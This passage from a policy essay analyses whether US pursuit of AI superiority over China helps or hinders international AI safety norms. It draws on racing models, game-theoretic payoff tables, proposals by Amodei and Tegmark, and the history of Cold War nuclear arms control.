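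This disorder counts against the containment reading. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington had not consistently adopted a racing posture. The November rule came after they wrote and weakens their example, but the controls had been lax until then. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on chip exports, then took until November 2026 to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Neither a determined policy of containment nor a determined policy of keeping dangerous technology out of a rival's hands would have allowed this.

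A more general objection is that many safety rules do not affect which country is ahead. Examples are a line for reporting accidents and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The presidents reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions in the same week as the chip rule, so China does not reject every American proposal as containment. The suspicion of containment is most justified for capability limits, and for testing requirements that the United States would enforce by withholding chips. Washington could weaken that suspicion by offering to license chips to any laboratory, Chinese or American, that passed agreed safety tests, because a government that only wanted to stay ahead would lose by making the offer.

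### How a race affects the leader's own caution

A leader that asks others to be careful must also be careful itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why it might not be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

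A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage over the team in second place, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can add precautions until the two are equal:

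s − Δ = s × (1 − e), which gives s = Δ ÷ e

If the lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (e), the leader can choose complete safety. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Increasing the lead to 0.6 would reduce the risk to 40%, and cutting enmity to 0.5 with the lead still at 0.2 would reduce it to 60%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams and a µ of 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

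| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their position. They then all choose the same precautions, whereas a leader that can see a close competitor has a reason to cut corners. Adding competitors generally increases the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is at least 80% in all three cases.

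This finding counts against process norms that require rivals to share information, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. Their result suggests that governments should be more willing to exchange safety methods than to reveal exactly how capable their systems are.

The model also gives a reason to worry about the language of superiority. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the model. If a campaign doubled a country's lead but also doubled enmity on both sides, the leader would be as reckless as before.

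These results depend on several assumptions. Because a team's score is c − s, every precaution slows it down. When µ is low, teams differ little in skill, so risk-taking decides who wins. The race has a single prize, each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Enmity is fixed, and the teams cannot negotiate. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models research itself as the source of a danger that all firms share, and lets competitors see a firm's internal progress only after a delay.

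Experimental evidence supports part of this argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier actions and their own position. Those who were behind in the game were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

One objection to the third premise comes from the model itself, which implies that a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. The argument that a country should negotiate from strength starts from this implication. But a government trying to lengthen a lead of only a few months will be reluctant to give up any of it for safety.

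Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes safety work less useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little if competitive pressure prevents its developer from stopping when the test finds them. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A racing government could therefore run every test in its own proposed norm and still be unable to act on the results.

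In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) denies that safety rules slow a country down. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that giving up oversight brings none of the benefits its supporters expect, which are a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

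The papers disagree about whether safety rules slow AI progress. Rendall and colleagues state that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise assume that racing means trading some safety for speed. Each side may be right about different rules. Clear liability rules could encourage businesses to adopt AI, but testing a finished model for a month still delays it by a month. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental policy, as Abiri notes, and may not apply to a race measured in months.

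If Abiri is right, safety rules are easy to follow, so a government that rejects them in the name of competition has a poor excuse, and one that follows them does little to prove its sincerity. But a government's conduct depends on how much it believes the rules would set it back. The Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to avoid regulation, and it will act on that belief whether or not it is correct. The third premise therefore holds for rules that could delay the most advanced models, as long as the lead is short or the leader thinks it is.

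### Whether the rival will hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the rival's choice with a series of payoff tables. They begin with the view of those who favour racing and revise it in three steps. The numbers show how much a country values each outcome:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
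| After counting the risks of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here each country ranks the outcomes as a trustworthy government did in the earlier example, and does best by copying the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

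The argument depends heavily on the last step. In the third row, racing is better than restraint if the other country races and no worse if it holds back, so a cautious government would still race. Restraint becomes attractive only once cooperation brings benefits of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect those benefits to include joint safety research and a lower risk of war, and they think verification and enforcement would make cooperation more likely to succeed.

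Even in the bottom row, a country that is sure its opponent will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The table therefore supports the fourth premise for a rival that is already sure the leader will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its opponent would race whatever it did. They consider such certainty unrealistic because each country's conduct influences the other's. A government that races may convince its opponent that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it says it is responding to.

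China's behaviour is the best evidence against the premise that a superiority policy automatically sets off a matching one. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, despite years of American talk about winning. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. Abiri sees the two countries as more alike, arguing that competition has already constrained regulators' ambitions in both. The papers expressing doubt that a race is under way are not independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a programme that a government would have good reason to hide.

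A rival may take precautions out of self-interest, whatever it believes about the leader's motives. Rendall and colleagues observe that no country wants its competitor to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. By the same logic, a country that learned how to make powerful AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intended would have reason to tell its rivals, and they would have reason to listen.

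The remedies in the three papers differ in how much trust they require. Abiri argues that regulation at home serves a country's security even while it competes, so his remedy requires none. Rendall and colleagues favour safety research that countries conduct together or share freely. They doubt that limits on capability would last, because better algorithms would eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more willing to consider an agreement not to build AGI. They also discuss deterring opponents by threatening to sabotage their most advanced projects, but are unsure whether this would reduce the danger or lead to war.

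The claim that a rival will not restrain itself is therefore too broad, because China can adopt precautions against its own accidents whatever Washington does. The claim is much stronger for a cap on capabilities, since a country that holds back alone could become vulnerable to one that does not. Chip controls may make restraint harder to secure, even when their purpose is safety. They are meant to keep Chinese laboratories behind, and participants in the race experiment were most inclined to abandon safety when they were behind.

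## The case that superiority gives a government the means to secure safety norms

People who favour American leadership argue that if close competition makes developers careless, a country that is far enough ahead has room to be careful and may be able to persuade or compel others to be careful too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy of this kind, which he called the "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage in order to attack it. Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported the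 coalition.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since founded an AI investment fund, made a similar case the same year in *Situational Awareness*. One part is headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He expected AGI as soon as 2027 and thought the survival of the free world was at stake, according to a critical review by Kannegieter (2024). *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his story of national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes.

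Amodei has kept his aim, but by 2026 he was writing less about scaling quickly and more about denying chips to China and passing binding safety law at home. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from some of what he recommends, which is a reason to examine his case closely but does not refute it. The case combines claims about bargaining, time, markets and enforcement, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong.

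### Bargaining with a rival that expects to lose

The premises of the bargaining argument are that a rival accepts limits only if it expects to do worse without them, that a large lead creates that expectation, and that the leader would still rather reach an agreement than keep racing. Amodei hoped in 2024 that isolated adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety, arguing that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead, and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

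Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI's benefits are worth 100 to two governments together, and that racing would destroy 30 of that through accidents or conflict. If each government has an even chance of winning, each expects 35 from racing, so both gain from any agreement that gives each more than 35. If one has a 90% chance, it expects 63 and its rival expects 7. An agreement would still save the 30 that racing would destroy. The lead lets the stronger side demand better terms, but an agreement is worthwhile because racing is dangerous, whether or not anyone is ahead.

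A lead does help when both governments are overconfident. If each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 52.5 from racing, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. An unmistakable lead would correct the weaker side's optimism, so the bargaining argument is strongest when the lead is visible. A lead of a few months on disputed benchmarks may not be visible. A rival that recognises its weakness will also ask what stops the leader from making further demands later, which is the assurance problem that Schelling identified.

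Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the premise that winning is worth anything. He calls the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In the example, he would put the loss from racing near 100. On that view, the leader can't bargain by threatening to race, because racing would ruin the leader too.

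Tegmark would have each country push ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals, under national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could give quantitative guarantees of safety. In a later comment, Tegmark stressed that this does not depend on a treaty, because neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting its own companies build something that would take power away from it.

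The dispute depends on how likely a loss of control is and whether governments can be convinced of it. Amodei takes the danger seriously, but he told ChinaTalk in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, that the evidence was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He thought treaties or shared goals might make things "10% safer", and that governments should take the 10%. Tegmark's plan needs officials who share his alarm, but American officials have publicly dismissed existential risk. Amodei's plan assumes that China would respond to a widening gap by agreeing to a settlement. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that he ignores the security dilemma, in which China would respond by racing harder.

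### Whether speed makes rivals safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also worries about misjudgement, but she recommends speed as the remedy. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states cannot gauge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

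Passing through this period quickly would leave less time for miscalculation, provided that governments could follow each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and computing power. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Kreps says the White House's AI Action Plan helps because outsiders can audit the openly available models it endorses.

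This argument supports fast and visible progress, which is different from superiority. A government seeking a decisive lead has good reason to hide its progress, and Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may suffer. Visibility also has risks, since disaster in the race model described earlier was least likely when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability.

Kreps's assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away is also doubtful. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so racing could shorten it only a little and would leave less time for precautions.

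### How much safety a seven-month lead can buy

The argument from slack is more modest than the bargaining argument because it does not require the rival to agree to anything. It assumes that safety work takes time, and that a leader can give up some time without losing first place and will use it for safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead, for example, might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the lead as a "buffer" that democracies can "spend".

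How long can a leader pause before its rival catches up? Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's usual pace. Let r be the part of the lead it wants to keep, and v the rival's speed as a multiple of that pace. The longest full pause, s, is:

s = (L − r) ÷ v

Take a lead of seven months, the top of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity. If the leader is willing to let its rival draw level, so that r is zero, the formula gives these results for that lead, and for a shorter and a longer one:

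| Lead at the start | Rival at the leader's usual pace | Rival 1.5 times as fast | Rival twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 4.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 11 months | 11 months | 7.3 months | 5.5 months |

Few governments would use up their whole lead on a pause. A government with a seven-month lead that wanted to stay three months ahead could pause for four months if its rival kept to the usual pace, but for only two if the rival moved twice as fast. If it followed Amodei's example and used a quarter of its lead, it could pause for less than eight weeks.

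Uncertainty about the lead further shortens the pause a government can risk. Suppose officials think the lead is equally likely to be 3, 7 or 11 months. The average is still seven, but a four-month pause now has a one-in-three chance of putting them behind. If they insisted on being certain of keeping a three-month lead, they could not pause at all. The low figure is plausible, since Raschka's benchmark comparison put the gap at about three months.

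A faster rival would eventually catch up even if the leader never paused. At 1.5 times the leader's pace, it would close a seven-month lead in 14 months, and each month the leader paused would let the rival catch up two months sooner.

The rival's speed depends partly on what the leader does. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "distillation", training their models on the outputs of American ones, and of using American models to speed up their own research. If American companies held back their newest systems during a pause, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Chip controls could also slow the rival. If they cut its speed to half the leader's, the leader could pause for 14 months before losing a seven-month lead. This is why Amodei prefers controls to acceleration alone, which uses up the time for care that a lead is meant to provide. But Beijing cites these controls as proof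 that the United States is trying to contain China, so the policy that provides the most time for American safety work also does the most to discredit American proposals abroad.

The formula understates how much caution a lead allows, because many precautions do not require a full pause. A leader that can give up four months of its lead could work at half speed for eight months. Outside testing of a finished model delays its release and revenue, but researchers can keep working on the next model in the meantime.

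A few months might be enough to test a model for dangerous abilities and repair its safeguards. But Tegmark thinks the control problem is far from solved and is willing to wait another couple of decades for AGI. On that timescale, the difference between a three-month and an eleven-month lead hardly matters.

In addition, companies decide how to use their country's lead. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier. Each could lose its place to a domestic competitor within weeks, however far behind China was. Brundage reports that outside testing before release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better testing procedures and part to competition. Amodei accepts that a common legal framework would have to restrain the companies. Without one, an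 American lead over China gives each company very little room to slow down.

### Rules that travel with the technology

A leading country might also spread safety norms by attaching conditions to the sale of its chips and models, if other countries want them and cannot find good substitutes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to outsiders. Members would also coordinate their safety testing and reject AI-powered repression. States that are less naturally aligned could join once they met the coalition's standards.

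Which country's models spread matters for safety. Anthropic cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) led one DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests. American reference models complied with 8%. Anthropic also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

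The weak point in this argument is the assumption that buyers have no substitute for American AI. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies win customers in poorer countries with models that are slightly worse but cheap and "good enough". Those buyers can then avoid American conditions without giving up AI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* adds that concentrating computing power in one country brings less geopolitical advantage if intelligence is cheap and widespread.

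The European Union's experience suggests that a government can spread its rules abroad without technological leadership. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a Lawfare article, McBride and Thierer (2025) describe how the EU exports its digital rules around the world although American companies dominate the technology. Access to a large market can also help spread rules, but this approach has a drawback, as they add that numerous AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers.

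A leading country can also export only the safety rules it has adopted itself. The White House leaves each country to make its own AI rules, so its export programme would spread American technology with whatever safeguards the developers chose, without requiring any testing. Amodei's approach avoids this problem because he wants binding tests at home as well as coordination abroad. His coalition could give allies and undecided states a practical reason to accept safety rules, but it has less to offer China, which it treats as an outsider.

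### Punishing violators

Someone has to detect and punish violations of a safety rule. Advocates of American strength think only a leading state can do this, because it controls chips that others need and has the intelligence agencies to catch violators. The argument holds only if the leader also punishes its allies and its own companies when they break the rule.

McBride and Thierer support part of this case by arguing that treaties are unreliable. They expect governments bound by a treaty to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and they say illiberal governments will never be bound at all. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competitors are very unlikely to grant. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because their goal was clear and the materials were scarce and hard to move. Countries do not agree on what a "safe" or "aligned"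 model is. McBride and Thierer therefore favour dialogue but call it foolish for the United States to accept formally binding limits, which rivals would use to catch up.

If states break their word whenever security is at stake, China has no reason to trust an American promise either, and superiority would replace safety norms instead of securing them as its proponents intend. The objection that states will break their word also applies mainly to binding limits on what AI can do. It is weaker against a channel for reporting accidents, which doesn't require anyone to open their code to inspectors.

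The leader's main penalty, withholding chips, is also flawed because the threat works only on a buyer that expects to receive them. The United States already denies China its most advanced chips, so it has little left to threaten and would have to offer to ease the restrictions instead. Enforcement against third states is easier, but it may not require one power to dominate the other. Tegmark suggests that once the United States and China had each adopted standards at home, they would have a shared interest in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world". Two equally strong rivals could do that, though smaller countries might find it no more legitimate than enforcement by one power.

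### Deterrence by dominance or by mutual vulnerability

The kind of deterrence a leader relies on matters if its strength is to keep the peace in the meantime. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. On this view, the leader is safe because nobody could hope to defeat it. Its rival remains exposed and must trust the leader not to use its advantage.

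*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues instead that no state can safely bid for AI dominance, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It still calls for the United States to compete and to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of terrorists' hands, but it warns against a race for monopoly.

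Mutual vulnerability makes a leader's call for restraint easier to believe, because the leader would suffer if it broke its own rule. But relying on mutual vulnerability has serious weaknesses. A nuclear power can wait for an attack before it retaliates, whereas a saboteur must act before the rival's project succeeds and so has to know how far the project has advanced. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stress how hard it is to tell military AI from civilian AI without intruding on a country's secrets. A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance.

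In his chapter, Karl Mueller argues that covert attacks might become common because a state that cannot tell who sabotaged its data centre cannot convincingly threaten the culprit. Like Rendall and colleagues, he warns that a mistaken fear could be enough to prompt an attack.

James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI will neither enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence against one. If he is right, such a power would still have a deterrent if it fell behind in AI, and so less need to sabotage its rivals. The leader could not count on dominance, since even an enormous economic and conventional military advantage would not let it safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Mutual vulnerability would continue whether or not either government adopted it as a strategy, provided that both understood this.

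### Whether a promise to spend the lead later is credible

A government that accepts the slack argument might say that it must build its lead now and will be careful once it is far enough ahead. As it stands, others have little reason to believe this promise, because it includes no date or amount and no way to tell whether the time has come.

The temptation to postpone is also likely to grow. As AI becomes more powerful, each month of advantage brings more money and military strength, so a government unwilling to give up a month of its lead today may be even less willing next year. Better evidence of danger would reduce that temptation, and Amodei expects that truly compelling evidence could change what governments are willing to do. But a rival that heard Trump resist new guardrails in order to preserve American leadership could fairly conclude that he meant to keep the lead rather than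 give up some of it for safety.

A law would be better evidence of a government's commitment to safety than a statement. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The law would apply to all American developers, so none would fall behind domestic competitors by complying, and foreign governments could see whether officials used their power to block releases. But officials might never use it, and a later Congress could repeal the law.

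A government could bind itself more tightly by fixing in advance how much of its lead it will give up for safety, and when. It might require three months of outside testing whenever independent evaluators put its lead above seven months. Officials would then have to argue about the measurement in public. The government could also start giving up some of its lead now. Delaying each major release by a month for testing would use up to a seventh of a seven-month lead, and would be better evidence of commitment to a rival than a promise to give up half of a two-year lead that does not yet exist.

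Even a binding promise of this kind would address only one of Beijing's worries. Careful testing makes an accident less likely, but it also makes the leader's systems more dependable, including those it might use against China. China would benefit more directly if the leader shared what it learned. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and a government could make such sharing its policy without waiting for its lead to grow.

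## Nuclear arms control between rivals who kept competing

For most of the Cold War, the United States tried to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons while asking it to accept limits on them, and Soviet leaders did much the same. They still signed a series of agreements, several of which lasted decades. A government seeking superiority can therefore still persuade a rival to accept limits, but seeking superiority affects which limits it proposes and what it keeps for itself. In each case below, it helps to ask who was ahead, whether the United States kept building, what it gave up, and whether the agreement lasted.

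### An offer from a monopolist, and a partial test ban

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Security Council members would lose the power to veto punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

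Soviet diplomats proposed the opposite sequence, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before they settled the controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its project while the Americans still had a monopoly, and American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was destroyed. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, while the commission was at work. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

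Historians still argue about whether Baruch's offer was sincere. Soviet leaders would have had trouble believing it either way, because the United States would have given up its weapons last, and a government that only wanted to prolong its monopoly could have made the same proposal.

By 1963 the United States had long since lost its nuclear monopoly, but it still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. That June President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In August the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but the American government wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet government would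 accept no more than three.

Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty is still in force. It spared the public much radioactive fallout but barely limited the competition, which is probably why both governments could accept it while one of them was far ahead. In the terms used for AI, it was closer to a process norm than a capability limit.

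### What the Americans kept for themselves in 1972

The next agreements limited the weapons themselves, starting with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Such defences threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival is likely to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the negotiations to a secret letter from President Lyndon Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build defences and more offensive weapons. He warned that if he gave in, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to follow, and both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

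The treaty that followed in 1972 is the main example in *The Purposes of Arms Control* by the historian John Maurer (2018). Maurer distinguishes three purposes governments have for arms control and connects each to a theory of what causes war.

People who blame war on arms manufacturers, military establishments and the attitudes they encourage want disarmament. They will accept modest agreements as steps towards dismantling the weapons and the interests behind them. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first want stability, so they try to restrict such weapons permanently and leave deterrence in place. Those who blame certain aggressive states want agreements that give peaceful states an advantage, and are willing to drop an agreement once it stops doing so.

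Maurer sees more than cynicism in the pursuit of advantage, since a peaceful state with superior forces may deter an aggressive one. A rival is unlikely to find this reasoning credible, because it casts the rival as the aggressor. The rival may still sign a treaty if it gains something else. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States gained a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage, and Japan gained an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific.

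President Richard Nixon's administration pursued both stability and advantage. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to stop anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) altogether. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted a dozen-site ABM system called Safeguard, because they expected American strength in electronics and computing to produce defences that the Soviet Union could not match.

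Laird and Packard accepted a limit only when they could not get the money to race. The Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard in August 1969 by a single tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for two sites at most and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to about the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and Soviet negotiators accepted the idea at once.

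Then the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites, and the Defense Department changed its position and demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The American negotiators later came down to two for one, but the Soviet side insisted on equality. Nixon and Kissinger decided that only equality was negotiable, and the ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, which the parties later reduced to one.

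Even so, the officials who wanted an advantage gained a lot. The United States could keep testing ABM components and researching more exotic technology. Laird and Packard valued testing so highly that they accepted a greater risk of undetected Soviet cheating to keep it. Over the Soviet delegates' objections, they also secured a clause letting either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. By the late 1990s, many of their successors thought the technology was ready and worried about missiles from smaller hostile states. When Russia refused to amend the treaty, President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave it. Maurer describes the withdrawal as in some ways the natural culmination of the treaty's original design.

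This treaty's equal limits protected the Soviet Union whatever Laird intended, so it did not need to believe in American goodwill. But the protection would last only as long as the United States had an interest in staying in the treaty, as Soviet officials could see from the withdrawal clause.

The companion agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) shows the same search for an edge. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower limit, but the agreement did not cover bombers or missiles carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target (MIRVs). The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, several years before the Soviet Union, and it roughly doubled its long-range warheads during the decade while keeping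 to the freeze on launchers.

The political scientist Brendan Green draws on declassified American records in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) to argue that this was deliberate. In his account, officials in the 1970s did not think the nuclear stalemate was permanent. They wanted to slow the Soviet missile buildup, which was outpacing America's and which Congress would not pay to match, and to shift the competition towards accuracy and other qualities in which they expected to do better.

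Green's and Maurer's evidence about motives within the American government is persuasive, but it does not make the whole policy a deception. Kissinger wanted both a stable balance and an American advantage, and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, sincerely wanted to stop ABMs. The advantage did not last, because Soviet engineers put MIRVs on their own, larger missiles. By the late 1970s, many Americans feared that these could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. A government that leaves a technology it leads in out of an agreement takes the risk that its rival will develop it too. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

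### Weapons built to be traded away

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. In December 1979 it adopted its "dual-track" decision to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

President Ronald Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither side should have any land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. By Perkovich's account, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who persuaded him, had a domestic motive: a hawkish administration sometimes has to appear to pursue arms control so that Congress will pay for new weapons. Many people then thought the proposal was designed to fail, because it asked Moscow to destroy missiles it had already deployed in exchange for NATO not deploying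 its own. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

Four years later, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted, to general surprise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspected each other's sites. The United States kept its sea-launched and air-launched missiles, where it was strong.

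Reagan's offer worked whether or not Perle meant it, because it was specific enough for the other side to accept. If the United States had then refused, everyone would have seen it reject its own terms, a risk a government doesn't take when it makes only a general appeal for restraint.

The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated, but suggests its leaders may have thought the military balance had shifted against them since 1987. A country has a reason to violate or leave an agreement that no longer suits it.

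Missile defence nearly prevented the larger cuts in long-range weapons. In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. When he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing on drastic reductions, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine the programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan promised to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. A government's promise to share a future lead is similarly hard to believe when it restricts ordinary exports to the rival it is trying to reassure.

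The two countries nevertheless signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, which limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Work on missile defence continued, and Moscow said it might withdraw from START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty. A second agreement, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, the Soviet weapons that had most worried American planners. The United States had wanted this limit for two decades. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002, freeing the United States to build missile defences, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

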